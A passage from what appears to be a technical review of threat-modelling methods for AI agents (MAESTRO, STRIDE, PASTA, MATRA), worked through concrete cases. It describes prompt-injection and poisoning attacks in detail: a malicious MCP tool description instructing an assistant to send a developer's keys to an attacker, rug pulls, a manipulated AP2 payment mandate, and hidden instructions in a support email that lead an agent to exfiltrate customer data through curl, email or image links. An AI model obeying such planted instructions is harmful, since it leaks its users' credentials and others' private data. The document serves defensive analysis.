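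To test resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds. They write in one place that this interval grew about 13-fold, which would be 91 to 104 seconds, and elsewhere that it grew to about 13 seconds, which is less than double. The smaller increase is more likely, because they give it more than once and several entries in their printed log are 12 seconds apart. Any monitoring program can slow down under heavy traffic, so an ordinary STRIDE question about denial of service would have covered this threat.

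The poisoning test is more informative. The researchers added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the history file, and the effects spread through the layers:

1. *Layer 2, data operations.* The history file contains the false reports.
2. *Layer 3, agent framework.* The module that sets the capture time reads the file and infers that the network is under serious threat. It chooses much longer captures. With a clean history, it had chosen a reasonable time, such as 34 seconds.
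3. *Layer 4, infrastructure.* The longer captures produce very large files, which take up memory and processor time.
4. *Layer 5, observability.* The detection modules take longer to work through the files, so the operator may learn of a real attack later.

The false records caused a shortage of computing power, although nobody had changed the agent's code. The text gives no figure for the longer captures. The researchers edited the file by hand, so the test does not show how an outsider could access it.

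Zambare and colleagues' layer analysis had not predicted the path, although they take the result as confirmation of MAESTRO's cross-layer modelling. They had listed layers 1 and 3 as the other layers that knowledge base poisoning would affect, but not layer 4, where the agent ran short of resources. They had also rated the attack hard to carry out, but described it as low-effort after the test. Raising its exploitability from 1 to 3 would have moved its score from joint lowest of the ten to joint highest.

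A STRIDE analyst would have found the start of this path by asking who can change the history file. To find the rest, they would have had to ask what the capture module does with the file's contents. MAESTRO also requires analysts to ask that second question, and the researchers answered it by running the attack.

The paper also assigns threats to layers inconsistently. It maps the ten threats twice, and four of them have a different main layer the second time. For example, memory manipulation moves from layer 1 to layer 3, and supply chain compromise moves from layer 6 to layer 2. These choices affect the cross-layer step, because a threat counts as cross-layer only if the analyst has put its cause and its harm in different layers.

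### Which of the 21 crossings matter

The seven layers form 21 pairs, and an attack can cross each pair in either direction. Huang does not say where the analyst should begin. The playbook's patterns narrow the search, because they include only 12 of the 21 pairs, apart from one pattern that covers all layers.

The other nine pairs are not obviously less important. One is layers 2 and 4, the pair in Huang's own example, which runs from 4 to 2. Another is layers 1 and 7. If an analyst put Copilot's model in layer 1 and the employee's chat window in layer 7, none of the specific patterns would match the step in which EchoLeak's data left the model.

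The playbook's earlier phases are more useful here. By phase 6 the team should know where trust changes and where its valuable data goes. It can then ask where an outsider's text and confidential data come together, and how either can leave the system. The team can answer both questions from a diagram of components and flows, which STRIDE and PASTA teams also draw. The layers help the team check whether the diagram is complete. A team that has written nothing under layer 5, for instance, has probably forgotten that logs can leak data and that attackers can alter them.

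Schneider looks for attacks with his own five zones and takes the threat types from OWASP's list, then uses MAESTRO's seven layers to check that he has covered the whole architecture.

A search for crossings between layers can also miss a path that stays within one layer. The playbook puts an agent's runtime, tools and workflow logic in layer 3. In Wang and colleagues' example of the leaked strategy document, all three tool calls are therefore in that layer, and nothing leaves it until the email goes out. The analyst still has to work out how the calls combine.

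*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, a program that scans an agent's source code for threats and labels them with MAESTRO layers. Leath and Huang ran it on a representative agent that could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats.

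The main result was a chain across three layers, with no permission check in the code between the model and the tools. A user's message reached the model (layer 1), the model's output determined which tools the agent called (layer 3), and the tools acted on outside systems (layer 4). Four findings that looked minor separately were part of one problem in which data repeatedly crossed a trust boundary without validation.

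Leath and Huang argue that STRIDE alone cannot reveal this chain. However, TITO found it by tracing data through the code, and the command they print has separate options for attack paths and MAESTRO. They do not report what TITO finds without the MAESTRO option, so it is unclear how much the layers contributed. They are also promoting their own tool, which so far covers mainly layers 1 to 3.

In its chapter on other frameworks, the MAESTRO playbook calls MAESTRO and STRIDE complementary and assigns every STRIDE category to at least one layer. It places tampering mainly in layers 2 and 3, for example, and repudiation in layer 5. For a comprehensive company assessment, it recommends applying STRIDE first and then MAESTRO for more depth on AI. The two are easy to combine because each problem can be described by the layer where it occurs and the STRIDE category for what goes wrong there.

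### A protocol for agents that pay

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules by which an AI agent can shop and pay for its user. It has five roles:

- the *shopping agent*, which finds products and fills the cart;
- the *merchant*, who signs the final checkout;
- the *credential provider*, which issues a payment token;
- the *payment processor*, which settles the payment;
- the *trusted surface*, where the user sees and approves what the agent may do.

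The user's approval takes the form of signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Both contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the checkout that the merchant signed, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.

If the user is present, they approve the final purchase. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, also lets the agent buy while the user is away. In that case, the user first approves open mandates, which set limits such as a maximum price. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the other parties check that these mandates stay within the limits.

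The signatures protect a mandate once it exists, but not the catalogue text, tool results and messages the agent used to write it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to analyse how an attacker could exploit this gap. They divided a purchase into five phases and defined five ways of deploying the protocol, including one where the shopping agent and the merchant share a tool server. In August 2026 they listed 48 threats, recording the attacker, point of attack, access required and goal for each.

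No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so they built a test version and demonstrated five attacks on it. One begins with a user who asks for a camera costing no more than $50:

1. The shopping agent has a sub-agent that compares each mandate with the user's request. An update to its prompt has weakened the rule, and it now accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the system will determine the payee at checkout.
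3. The merchant's quote tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies this into the open mandate, which now has an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The sub-agent raises no warning. The trusted surface shows the user the higher limit as a margin for checkout, and he approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the final mandates.

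Every signature is valid, so checking signatures cannot stop the attack. Aviv and colleagues propose several defences in ordinary code. These include having the trusted surface show the exact maximum and reject any amount above the user's original limit. It would also reject a missing payee restriction unless the user had explicitly authorised leaving it out.

The attack combines three threats from the catalogue: the changed prompt, the misleading terms and the manipulated quote. The catalogue assigns the first two to layer 1 and the quote to layer 3. An analyst who looked only at where the attack moves between layers would miss the connection between the prompt and the terms, although the attack depends on it.

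MAESTRO's contribution to the catalogue is also hard to separate from the rest of the method. Aviv and colleagues used the layers to identify threats and label the points of attack. They added the phases, deployments and descriptions of attackers themselves, and grouped the finished catalogue by the part of the protocol that fails, not by layer.

The deployments affected the risk ratings. Each rating is the average of two scores out of ten, a standard severity score and a score for features specific to agents, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations rather than observed crimes. When a single agent reuses a mandate, the rating is (8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.3. When several agents can reuse the mandate at the same time, the agent-specific score rises to 5.0 and the rating to 6.7.

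Eight of the 48 threats rate as high in at least one deployment. Eight outside raters later applied the same scheme to a sample of 25 threats and matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. People can evidently agree on how severe a threat is once it has been described, but these ratings don't show whether they would have found the same threats.

### STRIDE-GPT against the catalogue

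Aviv and colleagues used STRIDE-GPT to see how much of the catalogue STRIDE would produce. STRIDE-GPT is an open-source tool in which a language model generates a STRIDE analysis from a system description. They also considered ASTRIDE and the 2026 version of STRIDE-AI, but found no public materials for reproducing either.

They ran STRIDE-GPT with GPT-5.3 once for each of the five deployments. The deployment descriptions included the protocol's roles, mandates and phases but none of MAESTRO's terms or the catalogue's threats. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios.

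A newer model, GPT-5.5, then compared each catalogued threat with all 124 scenarios. It recorded a full match if one or more scenarios covered the component, the failure, its effect and the relevant deployment, and a partial match if they covered the core failure and its effect but omitted or generalised some detail specific to AP2. The researchers checked every proposed match by hand and downgraded one from full to partial.

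| Family of threats | Total | Full match | Partial match | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation: a mandate differs from what the user intended | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Authority spoofing: an action appears to come from the wrong party | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain and trust roots: the system relies on malicious or altered software, tools or registries | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| State binding: an approval no longer matches the transaction or its context | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
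| Accountability: the records do not show who was responsible | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 48 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT identified 32 of the 48 threats (67%) at least in part, and 40% in full. All 124 of its scenarios matched something in the catalogue, so it found no threat that the catalogue lacked.

STRIDE did best on authority spoofing, where it missed only one threat in nine. Most of these threats involve false identities, stolen keys or excessive rights, which STRIDE already covers. It did worst on accountability, where it missed four of seven. That is surprising, because STRIDE has a category for repudiation. The accountability threats include missing audit trails and deletion rules that destroy the evidence needed in a dispute. An analyst could find both by asking who might later deny a purchase, so the lack of a suitable category does not explain all the misses. A skilled analyst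 might have found more threats with the same six categories.

The four misses in semantic manipulation support the case for a supplement more directly. In these threats, the protocol works as designed but the outcome isn't what the user intended, as in the camera purchase. STRIDE-GPT still found six of the ten, so the category names did not prevent it from finding them.

### How much the comparison can prove

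The comparison uses the MAESTRO-derived catalogue as its answer key, so MAESTRO scores 48 out of 48 by definition. The catalogue also came from a long, specialised study that made several additions to MAESTRO, whereas the STRIDE results came from five automatic runs. A difference between them may therefore come from the effort or the extra structure rather than MAESTRO's layers.

Two features of the design could have changed the score. Both sides worked from the same definitions of AP2's phases and security properties, which may have made their results more alike. Each deployment also had only one run, although a language model can produce a different list each time, and combining several runs could only have added matches. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge both features.

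The matches were checked more carefully than the misses. Two outside annotators with experience in security and multi-agent software examined the 16 missed threats. They agreed on 15, settled the last one by discussion, and concluded that all 16 were valid and different from the threats STRIDE-GPT had raised. This is good evidence that the catalogue is not padded. But the annotators worked from the catalogue and the AP2 documentation, not from STRIDE-GPT's scenarios, and the paper's own manual check left out the misses, so nobody would have corrected GPT-5.5 if it had overlooked a match.

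The finding that STRIDE-GPT added nothing new also has limits. A scenario counted as covered if it even partly matched a catalogued threat, so an unusual detail could be overlooked if the scenario matched a broad entry. Any threat missing from both the catalogue and STRIDE-GPT's output would not appear in the comparison.

A fairer test would give two equally skilled teams the same description and the same amount of time, with one team following attack paths with STRIDE and the other using MAESTRO. It would then measure how many independently known attacks each team found. Neither Aviv and colleagues nor Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, in their study of three techniques, attempted this.

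A team with a new system can still start with an automatic STRIDE run, which takes little time and here at least partly reproduced two thirds of a specialist catalogue. The team can then spend the time it saves on the areas the run handled least well. For AP2, those were the evidence for disputes and the text that shapes an agent's decision before anyone signs.

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner for the threats they catalogued. It inspects code, compares the rules that different roles apply, and runs trial attacks. In tests on their own AP2 system, the three techniques together detected 14 of 18 cases. They missed the other four in every run, including one in which several sub-agents each take a valid action but together produce a mandate that goes beyond what the user intended.

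## A malicious tool server: tracing the attack path and drawing its tree

Google's payment protocol has fixed roles, so analysts can examine all of them before any purchase. A coding assistant, however, gains a new part whenever its user connects another tool. Schneider uses such a case to demonstrate his method of tracing an attack through an agent's activity and then drawing it as an attack tree.

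In his example, a software developer has an assistant that can read code, start builds and deploy services through MCP. The developer adds a tool for a popular package manager, a program that fetches the outside libraries a project depends on. The tool's author wants the developer's credentials so he can publish code with a hidden back door under the developer's name.

### How a tool can instruct an agent

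An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. For each tool, it supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The program around the model adds these to the model's prompt, and the model reads the descriptions to choose a tool. *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes how an attacker who manipulates the descriptions can influence which tools the agent uses and how it uses them. The agent may seem to work normally while it leaks data.

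A poisoned tool description is a form of indirect prompt injection because it contains instructions to the model as well as an explanation of what the tool does. The developer may never read the description. In *Every Component Passed Review*, the slides for a June 2026 talk, Schneider says that developers often decide to trust a server after reading only its introductory page.

A tool can also change after the developer has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The server may replace a clean description with a malicious one, or keep the description and change the program behind it. Both attacks work because people and agents trust a tool's description and behaviour without checking them. Schneider does not consider either attack a flaw in MCP itself.

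### The path through five zones

Schneider divides an agent's activity into five zones and asks where malicious data enters, what it triggers and how it spreads from there.

| Zone | What it covers | In the developer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Everything that enters the model's text | The developer's requests and the tool descriptions |
| 2. Planning | Interpreting the goal and choosing tools | Choosing tools by their descriptions |
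| 3. Tool execution | Calls to outside functions | Several MCP servers with different rights |
| 4. Memory | What the agent keeps between steps and sessions | The conversation and stored tool results |
| 5. Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | Nothing, since there is only one agent |

The theft then runs as follows:

1. The developer installs the server. Its description, which tells the agent to send the user's keys to an outside address for checking, enters zone 1.
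2. The developer asks about the project's dependencies. In zone 2, the model reads the description and adds a credential check to its plan.
3. In zone 3, the agent sends the keys to the attacker and also looks up the dependencies.
4. The developer receives a correct answer with no sign of the theft.

An analyst can describe all of this with STRIDE. A package that imitates a well-known one is spoofing, the hidden instruction is tampering with the agent's input, the use of the developer's rights is elevation of privilege, and the loss of the keys is information disclosure. But the analyst may miss the tampering if the diagram has no arrow for the tool's description. A typical diagram shows only the agent's request to the tool and the result coming back, because developers think of the description as documentation. Schneider lists tool descriptions under zone 1, and his slides recommend using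 the method alongside STRIDE.

### The eight steps

The full method has three phases.

*Discovery*

1. Assign the parts of the system to the five zones, and mark the data flows and trust boundaries.
2. List every place in each zone where an attacker could introduce something.
3. From each entry point, walk a realistic attack through the zones. At every step, ask what could go wrong, what would prevent it and what happens if that control fails.

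*Formalisation*

4. Draw attack trees for the most dangerous paths.
5. Tag each node with a risk from the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications.
6. Choose controls, and look up which requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, correspond to them.

*Validation*

7. Ask of each control what happens if an attacker bypasses it, if somebody misconfigures it, or if the attacker knows about it and adapts.
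8. Check whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which is Willison's "lethal trifecta". Then check the coverage of the whole model, for instance against MAESTRO's layers.

PASTA teams also draw attack trees, but they start from earlier attacks, whereas Schneider derives his scenarios from the system's entry points. His method is therefore better suited to an agent whose tools are too new to have a history of attacks. The sixth step was added later, and the June slides still show seven steps.

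The slides also include a 13-question checklist for the boundaries between zones, in which any answer other than "yes" is meant to indicate a gap. But "yes" is the bad answer to seven of the questions, including whether poisoned data survives from one session to the next. A team would need to reword those seven before using the list.

### The tree as a formula

Schneider publishes this tree for the case, which he describes as simplified:

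- The attacker steals the developer's credentials (AND)
  - **A**: The developer installs a malicious server that looks harmless
  - **B**: Malicious instructions reach the agent (OR)
    - **B1**: The tool description contains hidden instructions
    - **B2**: A legitimate tool turns malicious through a rug pull
  - **C**: The server has access to stored credentials
  - **D**: The agent can make network calls to the attacker's address

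As a formula:

theft = A AND (B1 OR B2) AND C AND D

The attacker therefore needs either A, B1, C and D or A, B2, C and D. Negating the formula gives the defender's options:

no theft = (not A) OR (not B1 AND not B2) OR (not C) OR (not D)

The attacker needs A, C and D, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. He can use either B1 or B2, so a defender who wants to stop him at that step must block both. A company that scans every tool description perfectly but never checks for later changes has not closed the middle step.

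### Where the tree goes wrong

The formula wrongly excludes the attack in B2, which involves a legitimate tool. The developer may have installed an honest server from an honest author, whose account an attacker took over months later. Nobody installed a malicious server, so A is false and the company is safe according to the formula.

The fuller tree in Schneider's slides partly fixes this. Its first node covers a "malicious or co-opted" server, and one branch below it is a compromise further up the supply chain. If "co-opted" includes servers that an attacker takes over later, the node is true in the honest author's case. But then a check at installation can no longer block it, because there was nothing to find when the server was installed.

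It is clearer to attach the malicious installation only to the branch that needs it:

theft = ((A AND B1) OR B2) AND C AND D

The defender's options become:

no theft = (not C) OR (not D) OR (not B2 AND (not A OR not B1))

| Control | Node | In the published tree | In the redrawn tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet servers before installation | A | Stops the theft | Does not, because B2 remains |
| Check descriptions at approval | B1 | Does not, because B2 remains | Does not, because B2 remains |
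| Detect every later change | B2 | Does not, because B1 remains | Does not, because A and B1 remain |
| Keep credentials out of reach | C | Stops the theft | Stops the theft |
| Block connections to the attacker | D | Stops the theft | Stops the theft |

The correction weakens vetting more than any other control, because vetting is sufficient by itself in the published tree but in the redrawn tree works only together with a control that catches every change made after vetting.

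Schneider's eighth step, which checks for the lethal trifecta, would have exposed the error. The trifecta's three elements, untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, correspond to nodes B, C and D. Node A has no counterpart because the check applies however the text got in. A team that had vetted all its servers and considered the path closed would still find that the developer's session fails the check.

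### What tool pinning catches

The usual defence against rug pulls is tool pinning. When the developer approves a tool, the surrounding program computes a hash of its description and schema. It recomputes the hash before each call, and if it has changed, the developer has to approve the tool again.

This reliably detects a changed description, but not a server that keeps its description and changes what the tool does, because the hash stays the same. Schneider acknowledges this gap and relies on isolation, limits on credentials and network access, and monitoring to address it. Pinning also doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, because once the developer approves it, the program only checks that it hasn't changed.

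Vetting and pinning together leave one route open in the redrawn tree, in which a legitimate server changes its behaviour but keeps the same description. Such a server can, for example, put instructions in a tool result, which the slides add to node B as a third way for instructions to arrive. A company that cannot inspect the server's code has to stop this route at C or D.

### What it takes to block C or D

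Both nodes are harder to block than they look. Node C concerns the server's access to credentials, but in Schneider's account of the attack, the agent sends the keys. If the agent can read key files with some other tool, the malicious server needs no access of its own. Conversely, a server that runs on the developer's computer and can read the files itself doesn't have to instruct the agent, and is then ordinary malware. Node C should therefore read "the server or the agent can reach the credentials".

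Schneider asks what happens if one tool reads credentials and another sends them out. He answers that each server should run in its own isolated process, without shared memory or credentials. That prevents the servers from passing data to each other directly, but the agent can still read a key with one tool and include it in a call to the other. The keys therefore have to stay out of the model's context as well. For example, the surrounding program could hold the deployment key and use it when the agent requests a deployment, without showing it to the model.

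For node D, the Schneider slides list four exits: a direct call to the attacker's address, an encoded address on an approved service, an argument in a tool call that ends up in a log, and an image that the chat window or programming environment loads. Each of the other three nodes has three branches, so the fuller tree contains 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations. The company can block all of them at D, but only by closing all four exits.

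A list of permitted network destinations blocks the direct call but few other routes for stolen data. The slides claim that one such list covers EchoLeak, the MCP theft and an attack on several agents, but EchoLeak got past this kind of list through an approved service, a route included in the slides' own tree. The malicious server can also receive the data itself. If the attacker runs it on his own machine, its address must be on the list for the tool to work, and the agent can send it the keys as an argument in an ordinary call. Schneider also considers leaks through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. He advises logging DNS queries and letting each server look up only the domains it needs.

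C is therefore the better place for the main defence, with D as a second barrier. Together they protect only the credentials. The attacker wanted to publish code with a back door, and this assistant can already change and deploy services. The attacker could therefore use a poisoned description to instruct it to deploy that code, without stealing anything. That attack needs its own tree, with the harmful deployment at the root. The obvious control would be to require a person's approval before each deployment.

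### Tags from the OWASP list

After drawing the tree, Schneider tags its nodes so that others can connect them to known risks and defences. OWASP (2025) released the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December, after more than a year of work and with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and suppliers. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the list as a response to how quickly chatbots became agents that plan and act. The ten risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10, range from hijacking of an agent's goal to rogue agents, and include poisoned memory, failures that spread between agents and abuse of people's trust.

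Schneider gives the five nodes these tags:

| Node | OWASP risk | AIUC-1 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A: malicious server installed | ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities | E006, E009, B008 |
| B1: instructions in the description | ASI01, agent goal hijack | B002, B005, B006 |
| B2: rug pull | ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities | E009, B008 and, for pinning, B006.3 |
| C: access to credentials | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | B006, B007, D003 |
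| D: outbound network calls | ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | B006, D003, B008 |

A team can use the tags to look up OWASP's recommended defences for each risk, but the tags don't show how the nodes combine. A and B2 have the same tag, although they happen at different times and need different controls. A team that worked only from the tags could easily conclude that vetting at installation covers both.

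OWASP still uses the list to tag each case in its roundup of attacks for the third quarter of 2026. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 weaknesses from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

### From a risk to an auditor's requirement

AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Schneider, it has about fifty requirements and changes every quarter, and certificates last one year, with quarterly retests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, in the last stages of certification the company behind the standard helps the applicant close gaps and tests the running system, including with prompt injections and unsafe tool calls, before an independent audit of the evidence.

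OWASP's *AIUC-1* crosswalk (May 2026) maps the standard's requirements to the ten agentic risks and back. A link is primary if the requirement directly addresses the core of the risk, and secondary otherwise. For example, logging is primary for poisoned memory, which can't be detected without it, but secondary for goal hijacking, where prevention comes first.

The crosswalk does not claim that a company which meets the linked requirements is safe from the risk. Schneider quotes its caveat that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", and he treats the codes as candidates that the analyst has to check against the text of each requirement. The tree shows why:

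- *C and D.* Requirement B006 covers unauthorised actions by agents. Its first item of evidence is a configuration that shows which services and MCP servers the agent may reach. This fits both nodes well and applies by default.
- *A.* Requirement E006 is about checking the suppliers of AI models. Nothing in it obliges a company to check the author of a package-manager tool, so the code in the table promises more than the requirement delivers.
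- *B2.* When OWASP published the crosswalk, no requirement covered pinning. The standard's July release includes it as item B006.3, but as a supplemental control, which an auditor examines only if the company has included it in the audit.

The default requirements are thus strongest at C and D, where they matter most in the redrawn tree. But both nodes depend on B006, so a company that restricts the agent's access carelessly may weaken two barriers that look independent in the tree.

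OWASP also identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements. One is supply chain attestation, which proves where a component came from and that nobody has altered it. It includes pinning and signed tool descriptions. Schneider reports that the July release added supplemental controls for pinning and code signing but still has none for signed tool descriptions. Another is agent identity and runtime containment. The July release has supplemental controls for giving each agent a verifiable identity, but no requirement for a switch that stops a compromised agent.

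Schneider argues that the gaps lie on the boundaries between his zones, not inside them, but his own table only partly supports this. Four of the eight gaps, including supply chain attestation, clearly lie between two zones. Others do not, such as excessive use of computing resources, which he locates in "the agent loop itself". His practical advice does not depend on this claim. He tells teams to keep the tree as the main record and derive the audit evidence from it, because a team working from the standard's default list might remove pinning as unnecessary.

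### A practitioner's method

*Every Component Passed Review* (2026), the TROOPERS abstract for the June talk, describes Schneider as a security architect, penetration tester and trainer. His method comes from that work, and he sells assessments based on it. Neither his article nor his slides report a test of whether teams find more attacks with the five zones and eight steps than with STRIDE or PASTA. Schneider cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which practitioners understood attack–defence trees and found them useful. That supports the notation, but the study did not examine his method. The slides also give example figures without sources, such as an injection classifier that blocks about 85% of attacks.

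There is similarly little evidence for the AIUC-1 standard. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, said that no large long-term study has yet compared incident rates between organisations that use technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. He thinks the field is too young for one. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, expects AIUC-1 to need several cycles before auditors, suppliers and buyers know what it is worth.

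## OpenClaw: a risk assessment along PASTA's seven stages

Schneider's tree shows which controls would stop one theft. A company that could draw a dozen such trees also has to decide which to draw first and how much to spend on each. PASTA teams decide by starting from what the company could lose. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) also starts from potential losses in its assessment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run shell commands, change files, browse the web, send messages and keep a long-term memory. It scores several ways OpenClaw could harm its owner, then scores them again with extra controls in place.

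MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) adapts Special Publication 800-30, a guide to risk assessment from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than PASTA, which it does not cite. But MATRA and PASTA are similar enough that a PASTA team could reuse most of the study, and the differences show where PASTA needs changing for an agent.

### One developer and his assistant

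The owner in the study is a fictional developer who runs a small online booking platform by himself. He uses the messaging service Telegram to give OpenClaw tasks, such as checking the latest sign-ups or deploying a fix. An email plugin lets the agent read customers' support messages and reply on his behalf. The agent can also query the platform's production database, which the website, the payment program and a reporting dashboard also use. The agent's working folder holds the product's source code and a file of passwords and keys, including those for the database. OpenClaw can confine some tools to a Docker container, an isolated environment on the same computer, but this is off by default.

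The agent thus reads strangers' mail, can look up every customer and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Nobody approves its tool calls. OpenClaw has also had real security problems. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a catalogued vulnerability in its gateway, the program that connects the agent to its messaging channels, and malicious add-ons that spread data-stealing software to Macs.

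### Four steps beside seven stages

MATRA has four steps. The analysts collect documents, code and settings, and draw a data flow diagram from which they list the assets. With the owner, they rate the damage if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. They then draw an attack tree for each serious outcome, and finally estimate how likely it is. The steps line up with PASTA's stages roughly as follows:

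| PASTA stage | In MATRA | Change for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The owner rates each possible loss as low, moderate or high | Include losses from the agent's own mistakes |
| 2. Technical scope | Documents, code and settings | List every tool, plugin and memory store, and where each runs |
| 3. Decomposition | Data flow diagram and list of assets | Draw everything the agent could do, not only its intended work |
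| 4. Threats | Attackers with a motive and a way in, plus catalogues of AI attacks | Add a threat source without an attacker |
| 5. Vulnerabilities | No separate step; analysts weigh existing controls route by route | Treat prompt injection as permanent |
| 6. Attack modelling | Attack trees, without trial attacks | Run each attack many times |
| 7. Risk and impact | Likelihood times impact, recalculated for each set of controls | Test controls in combination |

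The order differs at the start, because MATRA's analysts draw the system before they ask about losses. This suits an agent, whose owner may not know what it can reach. The study's seven assets include the platform's customers, because the agent can write to them in the developer's name and an attacker could use it to ask for their passwords. An owner who listed possible losses before seeing the diagram could easily forget the customers. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) also argues for starting from assets as AI moves from standalone programs into agents.

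PASTA's fifth stage needs the largest change because looking for a flaw to repair does not suit prompt injection. Van hamme and colleagues still rate the likelihood of an injection as high and look instead for controls on what the agent can do after one.

PASTA is stronger at the fourth stage. The study considers four threat sources: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunist who plants text on web pages, and accidents. It does not consider add-on authors, although the email plugin is a community extension. A PASTA team that started with earlier attacks on OpenClaw would have found the malicious add-ons and probably put their authors near the top of its list.

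### What PASTA's authors offer for AI

Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana, who created PASTA, have both since worked on AI. *AI Hacking Services*, a page advertising security tests by UcedaVélez's firm VerSprite, goes through all seven stages. It lists data pipelines, training infrastructure, stored models and the interfaces other programs use to call them for the second stage, and attacks such as data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection for the fourth. This would help a company that trains its own model, but the description of the stages does not mention an agent's tools, memory or permissions. The page mentions autonomous agents only among the products the firm offers to test.

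Morana and Matteo Meucci wrote the first draft of the AI Testing Guide, which OWASP published in November 2025. The guide groups its tests into four layers (application, model, infrastructure and data) and lists "excessive or unsafe agency" among the ways AI systems fail. According to Morana's *Course Material*, it also contains a threat model for applications built in these layers. The guide is closer to OpenClaw's problems, but neither source explains how a PASTA team should adapt the seven stages to an agent, so the last column of the table above has no official counterpart.

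Critics doubt that adding AI threats to the stages would be enough. Zambare and colleagues, who tried MAESTRO on a network monitor, write that PASTA's system boundaries are "relatively fixed". They cite Juuso's objection that PASTA adapts poorly to systems that learn while they run, and add that it takes the attacker's goals and the data flows as given. Snyk's *MAESTRO* (2026) similarly counts PASTA among the methods designed for predictable software with clear boundaries. But *Understanding Advanced Threat Modeling in 2026*, by VerSprite, the firm behind PASTA, calls for continuous evaluation of the attack surface instead of diagrams made at one point in time.

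Continuous evaluation addresses part of the criticism, since someone can redraw the diagram the same afternoon the developer installs another plugin. But the agent also chooses a new route on every run, and no update schedule can keep pace with that. The analyst can only draw the routes open to the agent, as Van hamme and colleagues do when they list the ways data could leave without predicting which one the agent would take. A fixed diagram can therefore still be useful if it shows the agent's abilities rather than its intended workflow. The shell remains a difficulty because an agent can use it to write a new program at any time. Nobody can list such routes by name, so the analyst has to describe them by their effect, such as "any network connection from the shell".

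### The likelihood rule

Each MATRA tree has a harmful outcome at its root. The attacker's objectives are below the root, joined by AND, and the routes to each objective are below that objective, joined by OR.

The analysts rate every route as low, moderate or high. They compare the attacker's ability with the skill that the route demands, estimate how likely the route is to succeed against the existing controls, and combine the two in a lookup table. With low = 1, moderate = 2 and high = 3, the rest is arithmetic:

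likelihood of an objective = the highest likelihood among its routes

likelihood of the outcome = the lowest likelihood among its objectives

risk = likelihood × impact

The reasoning is that an attacker picks the easiest route to each objective but must achieve every objective, including the hardest.

The study lists nine harmful outcomes and rates the impact of all but one, poisoned memory, as high. Poisoned memory is rated moderate. A high-impact outcome can score only 3, 6 or 9, so even perfect controls cannot bring it below 3, which counts as moderate risk. This avoids the result in the 2026 version of STRIDE-AI, where a catastrophe with the lowest likelihood counts as a low risk. But because the eight high-impact outcomes share three possible scores, the scores give the developer little help in deciding which to tackle first.

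### A customer who wants other customers' data

In the study's main case, a malicious customer wants other customers' personal details and booking records. He has little technical skill, but he can write to the support address like anyone else.

1. He sends a support email with an attachment. The attachment contains hidden instructions, for example in a comment that the reader does not see or in characters of zero width.
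2. The agent opens the attachment as part of its job and follows the instructions.
3. It uses the shell to query the database for other customers' records.
4. It sends the records out. It can do this with a shell command called curl, with an email, or by putting them into the address of an image in its Telegram reply to the developer. Telegram loads the image by itself, much as Copilot's chat window did in EchoLeak. An ordinary link would also work, but only if the developer clicked on it.

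The whole attack takes one turn of the agent. Its two objectives are to manipulate the agent and to get the data out. Both are highly likely by default and the impact is high, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum.

The obvious countermeasure, turning on the container and cutting its network connection, leaves the score at 9. The table below shows why, and what happens when the developer restricts the addresses the agent may email and has a program clean the links in its replies. Van hamme and colleagues report the scores in the first, second and fourth rows. The other two follow from their rule if the three exits require about the same skill.

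| Controls | Shell command | Email | Image in a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | open | open | open | 9 |
| Container | blocked | open | open | 9 |
| Container and restricted recipients | blocked | blocked | open | 9 |
| Container, restricted recipients and cleaned links | blocked | blocked | blocked | 3 |
| Restricted recipients and cleaned links only | open | blocked | blocked | 9 |

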